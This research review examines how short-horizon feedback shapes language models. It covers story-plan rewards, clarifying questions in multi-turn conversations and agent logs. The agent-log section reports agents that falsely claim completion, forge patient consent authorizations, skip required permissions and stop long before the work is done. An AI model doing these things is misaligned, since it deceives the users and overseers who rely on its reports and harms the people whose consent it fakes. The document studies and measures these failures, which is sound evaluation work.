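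Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to make better plans without asking anyone to rate them. The model reads information about a novel so far and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the model then measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter the author really wrote. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step:

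$$\text{improvement} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without the plan}}\right) \times 100$$

If a plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5 percent and the plan gets a reward of 0.9. Improvements of less than 0.05 percent get no reward, those from 0.05 to 1 percent get 0.5, those from 1 to 2 percent get 0.9, and larger ones get 1.

This reward covers only one chapter, but it can reflect the author's foresight. Suppose an author mentions a locked drawer in chapter 5 and opens it in chapter 20. A rater who reads only chapter 5 may find the drawer pointless, but a plan that includes it will help predict the real chapter and so earn a higher reward. However, an equally good plan may earn nothing if it leads to a different chapter from the one the author wrote.

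Gurung and Lapata trained the model on chapters from 22 recent novels and tested it on four others. People who work in creative writing compared the resulting chapters. From 20 judgments per comparison, the researchers estimated that a reader would prefer a chapter based on a trained plan to one written without a plan 76.5 percent of the time, and to one based on an untrained plan 64.7 percent of the time. On plot alone, the estimated preference for a trained plan over no plan was 52.9 percent, close to chance. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to any of the models' versions.

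The experiment provides little evidence about endings. The model received an outline of the whole book and a short synopsis of the chapter it had to plan, so the book's author had already decided what to reveal and when. Gurung and Lapata also left out chapters near the beginning and end of each book. A harder version would remove the synopsis and include the final chapters, so that the model's plan determined how long a question stayed open.

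### Whether short pieces can teach delayed payoff

Long stories take a lot of work to generate and judge, so it would help if models could learn to delay a payoff by practicing on short ones. People discussing this online disagree about whether they can. Some argue that models hint at things they never develop, and that this fault is hard to correct in a short piece, where the payoff has to come immediately or not at all. Others reply that models make the same mistake in 200 words, so developers might as well fix it there before moving on to longer work.

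The doubters accept that the faults show up at 200 words, but they don't expect the fix to carry over to 5,000. They think training on very short pieces might mainly teach a model not to hint at anything. Such a model would leave fewer loose ends, but it would also have fewer questions to keep open, and its stories would probably become more predictable.

A little evidence suggests that the problem starts early. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote texts of about 250 words that averaged 4.56 for coherence but only 2.41 for surprise. Fine-tuning a Qwen model raised its surprise score from 2.13 to 2.40 but lowered its coherence score from 3.90 to 3.34. Low surprise may be normal at that length, though, since there is little room to set up an expectation and then overturn it.

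Short example texts could have a similar effect before any rater is involved. A model trained mostly on thousand-word examples may have trouble writing much more than that, and a shorter story has to settle its conflict sooner. But extra length alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Among the 320 model stories that Sui and colleagues tested, longer ones were no harder to predict, and the model stories in *StoryScope* averaged nearly 5,000 words but still tended to have tidy plots.

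An experiment could settle much of this by training two copies of a model on the same total amount of fiction, one on 200-word pieces and the other on 5,000-word stories. The same judge would read every piece in full. Both copies would then write long stories, and people would try to predict the endings as they read. If readers could predict the endings earlier in stories by the copy trained on short pieces, the length of the training texts would be at least part of the cause, even though the judge had read each piece to the end.

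## Ambiguous requests: guessing, asking and training on later turns

Ambiguous requests should test the short-horizon account more clearly than fiction does, because a rater usually can't see what a clarifying question leads to. Most of the evidence comes from simulated conversations, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant.

### Revealing a task piece by piece

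In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts, at most one per turn. Other tasks included writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and summarizing documents.

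Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. A model could ask, wait or guess, and a wrong guess carried no penalty of its own, because the user would supply the missing facts anyway. All 15 models still scored lower than when they received the whole instruction at once, by 39 percent on average. The rewording accounted for little of the drop, since models kept 95 percent of their original scores when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list.

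Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. So the models could often complete these tasks, but small differences early in a conversation could make them fail.

One such difference was how soon the model first tried to answer. Laban and colleagues could study this only for code and math, because in the other four tasks models mostly tried to answer on the first turn.

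| First attempt at an answer | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of the conversation than when they did so in the first fifth. This is only a correlation, since nobody made the models wait, and models may wait on different problems from those they rush. The simulation may also exaggerate the pattern, because a conversation stopped at the first correct answer, so a successful first attempt always came on the final turn. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that took place, that rule explains some of the high scores for late attempts.

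Another test gives better evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. The simulated user ended by restating every piece in a single message, which raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. When GPT-4o received the same list without the earlier conversation, it scored 90.9. The earlier turns, including the model's own failed attempts, therefore lowered its score by about 14 points.

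This may be because models keep building on assumptions from their earlier attempts instead of discarding them, as Laban and colleagues conclude. The answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer. The spreadsheet example, however, assumed that a corrected guess ends up as good as an answer given after a question. If the corrected answer is worth less than 0.625 instead of 0.95, asking is better even when correcting the guess takes the user no effort.

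### Disputes over the cause

Laban's simulated user supplies the next fact without saying that the model's last guess was wrong. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models may treat the lack of correction as approval and continue with the wrong assumption. They added a mediator model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from failed conversations, each paired with the full instruction.

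GPT-5.2 scored over 90 percent on complete instructions and 48.5 percent when the user revealed them gradually. The mediator raised the lower score to 72.6 percent. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons before answering fell from 94.7 to 60.8 percent and recovered to 81.9 percent with the mediator. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a system that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5 percent, while the mediator raised it to 73.9 percent.

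Liu and colleagues also argue that larger or better-trained models can't solve the problem alone, because the user's words leave out information the model needs. That may be true early in a conversation, but in this test the user has revealed everything by the last turn. The mediator, itself a language model, recovers much of the lost performance from the same conversation. One of its rules is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies, so much of its benefit may come from removing the early guesses. That would also fit Laban and colleagues' explanation.

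Liu and colleagues' explanation for early guessing is close to the short-horizon account. They call guessing early a rational strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. But they didn't compare models with different training, so this remains a hypothesis.

In the simulations described so far, the user never changed their mind. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user could also correct a detail or switch to a related task. By the end of every conversation, the user wanted exactly what the original test question specified, so the original answer key still applied.

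On school math problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99 percent when it received everything at once. It scored 96 percent when the user revealed two details later, 97 percent when the user corrected two details and 87.5 percent when the user switched tasks twice. With all six changes, it scored 80.5 percent. Late details lowered its score more in web research, from 65 to 46 percent.

Conversation length alone did not reduce accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87 percent of 200 math problems in a four-turn conversation with one change of each kind. It solved 87.5 percent when the user repeated earlier messages for three more turns, but 82 percent when the user made further changes in those turns instead. Tack and colleagues conclude that models have trouble keeping track of what the user currently wants. If so, part of the drop in long conversations is not caused by answering too soon.

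The most recent study, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reused 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7 percent when the whole task came in one message to 55.4 percent when it was spread over several turns. The table compares two of those models with GPT-4.1 from the original experiment.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
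| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 97 → 73 | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 |
| Math | 92 → 71 | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 |
| Databases | 93 → 46 | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 |
| Software tools | 95 → 63 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 |

The newer models have nearly closed the gap on code but not on the other tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, while the original experiment counted a correct answer at any turn. Even so, the database results don't look like progress. The improvement on code, which Chen and colleagues suspect is partly due to recent work on coding agents, makes it unlikely that the problem is inherent in conversation.

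Their results seem to contradict the finding that extra turns are harmless, though the two experiments roughly agree on math. When the user added two messages discussing a requirement without changing it, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. About two thirds of that fall came from the coding tasks, where three of the eight models lost between 22 and 31 points. The average loss was about 2 points on math, and there was no loss on databases.

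Mentioning a change could also mislead the models. When the user proposed a different requirement and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without the proposal, and the new errors often contained the rejected detail. It still fell by 7.5 points when the task, the proposal and the rejection were all in one message, so the difficulty isn't limited to long conversations.

These simulations show that models often answer before they know enough and then handle the consequences badly. They don't show why, because none of the comparisons so far changed how a model was trained.

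### Preferences based on the outcome of a question

Zhang and colleagues did change the training. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several right answers depending on what the person meant. A question about football, for instance, might mean the American game or soccer. Human annotators had already recorded the possible answers. For each question, the procedure had four steps:

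1. A small model that had learned from examples to ask clarifying questions wrote six of them.
2. For each recorded answer, a simulated user who wanted that answer replied to each clarifying question.
3. Another model read each exchange and gave a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question got a score equal to the share of simulated users who received the answer they wanted.

Training then made the model more likely to ask the higher-scoring questions. For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model on the same candidate questions, but had an existing reward model rank them before any user replied. That reward model had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

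| Model | Examples only | Questions ranked before the reply | Questions ranked by outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by outcome gave the best results for all three models. Ranking before the reply helped Llama 2 a little and made almost no difference to the others. A judge who sees only the question therefore seems to have trouble telling whether it is useful.

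Every model in the table asks a question every time, so the comparison shows which questions training favors, not whether it favors answering over asking. The outcome labels also relied on the recorded answers, which the reward model didn't have, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from the difference in horizon.

The simulated users were also unusually helpful, because they knew the answers to their own questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. This might explain why ranking by outcome also helped with questions with only one meaning, where Llama 2's score rose from 31.0 to 38.3.

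Another version of the model could choose between asking and answering. Its training compared one direct answer with the six questions and scored each by the share of users it satisfied, with ties going to the direct answer. Suppose two users want different answers. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, for a score of 0.5, while a good question can lead to the right answer for both and score 1. If the model asks but still gets one of the two answers wrong, the scores tie and the direct answer wins. This rule keeps the model from asking when a question brings no benefit, but it gives almost no weight to the user's time, since any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies a question.

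After this training, Llama 2 asked about 56 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version of this model on single-turn preferences, so we can't tell whether that would have made it ask less. Its choices of when to ask matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 52.1 percent for a model that asked equally often but at random. It was somewhat better at identifying when it could answer correctly without asking.

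The experiment shows that judging by outcomes can teach a model to ask better questions, but it is still speculation that human raters taught commercial models to guess.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer conversations and to tasks without a single right answer. Their method scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue after it. A language model plays a user with a particular goal, such as getting help with an article, and the reply's reward is the average score of the simulated conversations:

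$$\text{reward} = \text{average of}\left[\,S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + I\,\right]$$

Here $S$ measures success at the task, $N$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, λ sets how heavily length counts, and $I$ is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. To save computing time, the simulation covers only a few turns. A reply that asks a useful question can earn a high reward because the simulated user answers it and the final result improves. Each reply still gets a single reward, so the model can be trained on one reply at a time even as the reward takes in more of the conversation.

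The choice of horizon can reverse a judgment. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. One reply writes the function immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply first asks about the details. An AI judge that rated the helpfulness of only the two replies, without any later turns, preferred the finished function. An immediate test of task success gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the other reply contained no function to test. When the evaluation included two or three simulated later turns, the reply that asked questions scored much higher.

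Wu and colleagues then used these rewards to train models to help write documents. One reward measured task success, length and engagement for the reply alone, while the others used the same measures after one, two or three further turns. Models trained with the longer horizons produced documents closer to the target, in shorter and more engaging conversations. Because the measures stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of the horizon than ranking the questions with a separate reward model. However, it covers only one kind of task and one small model, and a measure that needs a finished document can give almost no credit to a question.

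The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to ask follow-up questions, and the version that kept training as it generated new simulated conversations.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents, similarity to target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, problems passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
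| Math, problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

CollabLLM's conversations were also shorter, by about 30 percent in the math task. A few questions can therefore leave the user with less to read, since the model writes fewer long answers to the wrong problem. Just telling the original model to ask questions helped with all three tasks, so it already had some unused ability. But the instruction also made it ask unnecessary questions.

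Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models, without knowing which. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 percent, and participants using it finished 10.4 percent faster than with the original model and 15.6 percent faster than with the model told to ask. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose.

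This is the best evidence here that training on later turns helps real users, and it involves open-ended writing. The satisfaction scores need some caution, because Zheng and colleagues found that questions can reassure people without making them notice errors. Reassurance is a less obvious explanation for the time saved. The comparison with the original model also doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, since CollabLLM had several kinds of extra training. The study would have needed a comparison group using a model trained on immediate rewards. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

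Rewarding a model only for its final answer in a conversation can help too. In a small experiment, Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their math conversations for fewer than 50 steps, rewarding the whole conversation if the last answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 64 to 76 percent on conversations with changing requests and stayed about the same on complete questions (94 percent before, 95 after). They did not compare this with training that rewarded each turn separately, so the gain may come from practice on conversations with changing requests, regardless of when the reward is given.

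Models can also learn to handle these conversations without a judge's ratings. Chen and colleagues gave a frozen copy of a model the complete task in one message and trained another copy, which saw only the conversation, to match the frozen copy's predictions. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models. Because both copies started with the same skills, the gain is further evidence that models often fail in conversation at tasks they can do.

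### Asking too much

Training a model to ask more clarifying questions can make it ask them when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM only on coding conversations, then tested it on ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3 percent for the original model and 15.4 percent for GPT-4o. But it directly answered only 72.3 percent of the clear questions, compared with 90.4 percent for the original model.

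Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are unclear. The model gained 36.6 points on ambiguous questions and lost 18.1 on clear ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the change helps overall only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. The paper's average gives the two groups equal weight, so it overstates how well a model that asks a lot would serve users whose questions are mostly clear.

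*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) avoids this problem by putting a price on each conversation. The model gets 1 point for working out what the user meant, then loses points for the length of its messages and for mistakes such as asking irrelevant questions or continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. The benchmark then applies the idea of regret to the whole conversation and compares the model's score, $R$, with two reference points:

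$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R}{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}}}$$

The planner is a program that is given the possible meanings and the questions that would separate them, but not the meaning the user has in mind. Normalized regret is 0 for a model that does as well as the planner, and 1 for a model that gains nothing by asking and only matches the best result from answering immediately. The table shows results for ambiguous factual questions, with at most five clarifying questions per conversation.

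| Model | Questions asked | Meaning identified | Normalized regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 80% | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asks a question and usually misinterprets the request. Llama 4 Scout is right slightly more often than GPT 4.1, but it asks nearly twice as many questions and scores hardly better than if it had answered immediately. K2-Think V2 asks about four questions and scores far worse than if it had answered immediately. Most of its penalty comes from the length of its messages rather than their number. If its messages had been as short as Gemini's, its total score would have been about 0 instead of −4.2. Gemini scored 0.66.

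Even Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much from asking as the planner did. Still, most of the 16 models and settings compared averaged at least one question per conversation. The test may make asking unusually easy because it includes only questions whose wording shows the ambiguity. A model might ask about an obvious double meaning but guess when a request leaves out a detail.

Asking questions helped less when users were less cooperative. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions but identified the meaning less often. With a user who contradicted earlier statements, its normalized regret rose to 1.0, which means that asking no longer had a net benefit. Results were also poor in product recommendations, where users had only a general idea of what they wanted. Of the three models tested there, the best had a normalized regret of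 0.99 and the worst 2.0.

All these figures depend on the token price and penalties that the benchmark's creators chose. For medical advice or an order that the user can't cancel, an extra question might be well worth asking. Regret estimates are inaccurate when the chosen values don't suit the task, and developers who train on such a score would pass those assumptions on to the model.

### Using the answer

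A clarifying question helps little if the model can't use the reply. Su and Healey (2026) studied this step separately in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. They used conversations about company finances in which some of the user's questions leave out a necessary detail, such as the year. They trained two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to imitate example conversations, without preference comparisons.

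Before this training, the models almost never asked for the missing detail. Afterwards, Llama asked for clarification on 68 percent of the ambiguous questions and Qwen on 71 percent, while the rate at which they answered clear questions directly fell by only 1 or 2 points. Examples alone can therefore teach a model to ask, which supports the rival explanation that models guess because their example responses contain too few questions. This doesn't show that commercial models learned to guess for that reason.

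Answering correctly was much harder. Even when the models rightly chose to ask about an ambiguous question, Llama's final answer was correct only 28 percent of the time and Qwen's 18 percent. Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is now using the user's reply. But their figures also include cases where the model asked about the wrong detail and the simulated user called the question irrelevant instead of giving the missing information, so the low scores reflect both badly chosen questions and badly used replies. Adding more synthetic conversations to the training data helped only slightly, and adding written-out reasoning sometimes made the results worse.

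Raters who imagined an ideal follow-up would therefore overrate these models' questions. Labels based on what the model actually did next, like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, avoid this mistake because a question that leads to a wrong answer gets no credit. But these labels can go out of date. If the model later gets better at using replies, asking may become the better choice in cases where a direct answer used to win, and training on the old labels would still discourage it.

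## Agent logs: stopping before the work is done

An AI agent works through a task by itself, running commands and using tools until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. Its logs record what it had done when it stopped and what it claimed to have done, so premature closure is easier to measure in agents than in fiction. Current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they also often stop with time left and work still to do.

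### When agents stop

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed runs from two benchmarks with generous time limits. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as solving puzzles and speeding up code, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both benchmarks score the work an agent submits during a run out of 100 and keep the best score, so an agent can't lower its score by trying something else after a good result.

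On AutoLab, the agent ended 66 percent of 665 runs itself, after using a median of 32 percent of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77 percent of 1,517 runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53 percent of that limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but nearly all the early endings came soon after the agent submitted some work, which suggests that it treated the task as finished.

The models differed widely. The last two columns below show the points each model gained on AutoLab after the first 5 percent of the budget. The left one gives points per full budget allowed, and the right one gives points per full budget of actual work.

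| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median budget used | Gain per budget allowed | Gain per budget worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32 | 119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 42 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 52 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51 | 60 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the least of the available time but progressed fastest while they worked. This is partly because early work usually brings the largest gains. But between 5 and 20 percent of the budget, when most of each model's runs were still going, Gemini progressed fastest of the seven models and GPT-5.5 third fastest. AutoLab doesn't penalize agents for taking longer, but a user who pays by the hour might prefer an agent that makes most of its progress quickly and then stops.

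To test whether agents stop because they are stuck, Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget. The run that had improved more recently was more likely to stop. Each time the gap since the last improvement doubled, the odds of stopping fell by about 41 percent on AutoLab and 35 percent on FrontierSWE.

Recent improvement had predicted stopping because agents tended to stop right after submitting work. Once the analysis included the time since the last submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26 percent of the time on AutoLab and 30 percent on FrontierSWE, compared with 47 and 44 percent for the other submissions in the same runs.

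In the AutoLab logs, agents that ended their own runs claimed in 86.7 percent of their final messages to have completed the task. In about a quarter of these messages, they claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. They mentioned the time in only 3.4 percent, and agents checked the clock in only a tenth of all runs, so the time remaining seems to have had little influence on most decisions to stop.

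About 11 percent of the stops came from faults in how the agent used its software rather than from a decision to stop. The agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a command as ordinary text so it never ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Including these stops would inflate any count of agents that treated the task as finished.

### Whether continuing would have helped

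An agent loses nothing by stopping early if it has already done all it could. To estimate how many points early stops lose, Zheng and colleagues matched each run that ended early with other runs by the same model on the same task. For example, a run that stopped after 40 minutes with a score of 60 would be matched with runs that were still going at 40 minutes with a score between 55 and 65. By the deadline, the matched runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

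Because the runs were matched, these gains can't be explained by an easier task, a better model, more time or a much lower score to improve on. On AutoLab, Zheng and colleagues also tried matching runs roughly on how long they had gone without improving and how much they had gained recently. The later gain was then 8.4 points, although the 95 percent interval ran from 1.8 to 13.8. The stopped runs therefore don't seem to have been the ones that had stalled.

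The matching can't rule out that an agent stopped because it had exhausted its approach in a way the score didn't reflect. Some later gain was also almost guaranteed, because the benchmarks keep the best score, so continuing can't lower it. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence. When a run improved, it typically gained 14 points on AutoLab and 10 on FrontierSWE, so the points lost by stopping early equal about a third of a typical improvement on AutoLab and nearly three quarters of one on FrontierSWE.

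The cost of a stop depends on how much the run still has to gain. Zheng and colleagues express the expected gain from one more step of work as

$$\text{expected gain} = \pi(x)\,\mu(g) - c$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the chance that the next step sets a new best score. It falls as $x$, the time since the last new best, increases. The average size of the improvement is $\mu(g)$, which rises with the run's headroom $g$, the gap between its best score and a level that other runs reach on the same task. The cost of the step is $c$. If the expected gain is positive, the regret from stopping is at least that large.

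In the logs, runs that had gone a long time without improving were less likely to improve again, especially on FrontierSWE, but their next improvements were not smaller. Improvements were larger when a run had more room to improve. For every 10 points a run trailed other runs by the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. In one AutoLab task, two GLM runs had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained 1.0.

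An agent that stops whenever it has just submitted something doesn't account for how far behind it is, so it makes its worst mistakes when it is far behind. It may have no indication that it is far behind, though, because it has no access to other runs' scores.

### How often other benchmarks find early stops

Three other 2026 benchmarks give very different figures. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act for patients in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one case, the agent had to find out which insurer would pay for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker in at most 150 actions. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 technical tasks with a 90-minute limit.

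| Benchmark | Runs counted | Share ended by the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoLab | All runs | 66% |
| BABA-Bench | Runs that missed a required outcome | 71% |
| SkillHorizon | Failed runs | 91% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Unresolved runs | 19% |

The low figure for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench partly reflects its time limit, because many runs time out before the agent might have stopped early. The average run lasted 89 of the 90 minutes allowed, and 79 percent of the unresolved runs ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. But the agents that ran out of time were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1 depending on the model, so slow progress was a bigger problem on these tasks than stopping early.

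In BABA-Bench, nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, and many misreported the result. Reviewers read the agents' closing summaries without knowing how the runs had gone. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32 percent came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome. The share of false claims was 12 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 70 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate.

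SkillHorizon found that agents stopped early more often on larger tasks. The smallest tasks required up to about 65,000 tokens of tool calls and results, and the largest required between half a million and a million. Each agent could make more tool calls than a reference program had needed to finish the task. Among failed final answers, the share submitted with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the tool calls unused rose from 2.4 percent on the smallest tasks to 54 percent on the largest. As a share of all runs, including successful ones, such early stops rose from 0.5 to 36 percent.

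In one of the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had to review and publish 81 pages. It submitted a final answer after finishing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 tool calls. When the software prompted it to confirm, it did so without doing any more work. Size alone doesn't force agents to stop, however. Grok 4.6 completed about half of the largest tasks, including one that required 256 bookings. It made all of them in 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which produced errors.

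Older models also varied widely. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents a written specification and an empty folder and had them write a complete Python library. It counted a run as an early stop if the agent declared itself finished within 100 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 never did this, GPT-5 did it in 13 percent of tasks, and a Qwen3 model that reasons before answering did it in 49 percent. The threshold is crude, since a small library may not need 100 turns, but every model had the same tasks.

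GPT-5, by contrast, never declared itself finished in about 85 percent of tasks, often because it had set up part of the library and was waiting for a user to tell it to proceed. This is almost the opposite of guessing when it should have asked. Waiting would be reasonable in a conversation, but no user was there to answer. On AutoLab, waiting for approval accounted for less than 2 percent of agent-initiated stops, so later models seem to have largely stopped doing this.

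### Skipped permissions, plans and tests

If judging work by its visible results makes agents rush, they will probably also skip steps that produce no visible result. BABA-Bench tests this with permissions. An agent must get the patient's consent before sharing records or acting on the patient's behalf, but getting consent doesn't itself move the case forward. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 broke at least one rule, and 164 of those 254 lacked a necessary permission.

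In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Sixteen runs reached all the required outcomes, and in each one the agent put a false patient authorization on a consent form. Claude Opus 5, for example, ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed how to revoke the consent, though it had never raised the subject with the patient.

These omissions don't look like shortcuts. Successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that broke none. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case, the rule-breaking run was shorter in only a third of the pairs. Agents also often knew the rule. Within each model, permission failures occurred in 29 percent of the runs that had read the guidance on consent and 39 percent of those that hadn't.

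When Vasudevan and colleagues set Muse Spark 1.2 to minimal reasoning, it became much more likely to skip or botch required steps, even when it still got the result. The share of runs that reached every outcome fell by 8.5 points, but the share that also followed every rule fell by 27 points.

The evidence on planning is weaker. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, models that used a planning tool more often tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), but the comparison covers only a handful of models that differed in many other ways. GPT-5 spent the largest share of its tool calls on planning but passed only 22 percent of the tests on average. Some models made one edit after another without running any tests, so errors accumulated until they were hard to trace.

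Agents also skip final checks. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which an agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75 but below the 0.95 needed to count as resolved. Seven models stopped on the same legal task with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. They could have used the remaining time to look for what was missing.

### Possible causes

Developers train agents largely on results that software can check, so ratings of single replies are only one possible cause of agents stopping early. Each possible cause should produce a different pattern in the logs.

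| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Ratings of single replies | Agents stop after any work that looks finished, including on tasks without tests |
| Automatic checks | Agents stop once the visible tests pass but continue while one fails |
| Limits on run length or penalties for cut-off outputs in training | Agents stop after a similar number of steps, however large the task |
| Poor self-checking | Agents wrongly claim completion, and continue if they learn what is missing |
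| Harness instructions | The same model stops at different points in different software |
| Unwillingness | Agents stop earlier on work they object to than on equally hard work |
| Lack of ability | Agents stop when they get stuck, and do better when shown the steps |

The clearest pattern in the AutoLab logs is that agents stop right after a submission. Training on ratings of single replies could teach this habit, because a rated reply ends once there is something to judge. Training on checked results could also teach it, because the run ends when the agent submits its work, and a program then scores the submission. So we can't tell from this pattern which kind of training produced it.

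Some evidence suggests that automatic checks affect when agents stop. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the tests visible to the agent cover only basic behavior and a few simple examples, while hidden tests determine most of the score. An agent that has learned to work until the visible tests pass would stop with a good but incomplete result, as in the legal task. In SkillHorizon, agents usually returned to a goal after a visible failure. They failed to recheck only 5 percent of failed goals on the smallest tasks and 10 percent on the largest.

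The AutoLab results fit this explanation less well. Agents stopped soon after about 6 percent of submissions that set a new best, compared with 16 percent of those that repeated the previous score. If success prompted agents to stop, they should have stopped more often after a new best. But these tasks have no pass mark, so an agent may not treat a new best as success.

Length limits in training could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped early in SkillHorizon. The largest tasks required roughly 10 to 20 times as many business operations as the smallest, and the allowance of tool calls grew with them. When Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted a failed final answer, it had typically used 82 percent of its allowance on the smallest tasks but only 4 percent on the largest, so it made about the same number of calls on both. GPT-5.6 Sol's use fell only from 91 to 46 percent. It made several times as many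 calls on the largest tasks, so a habit of stopping after a fixed number of calls can't explain its early stops.

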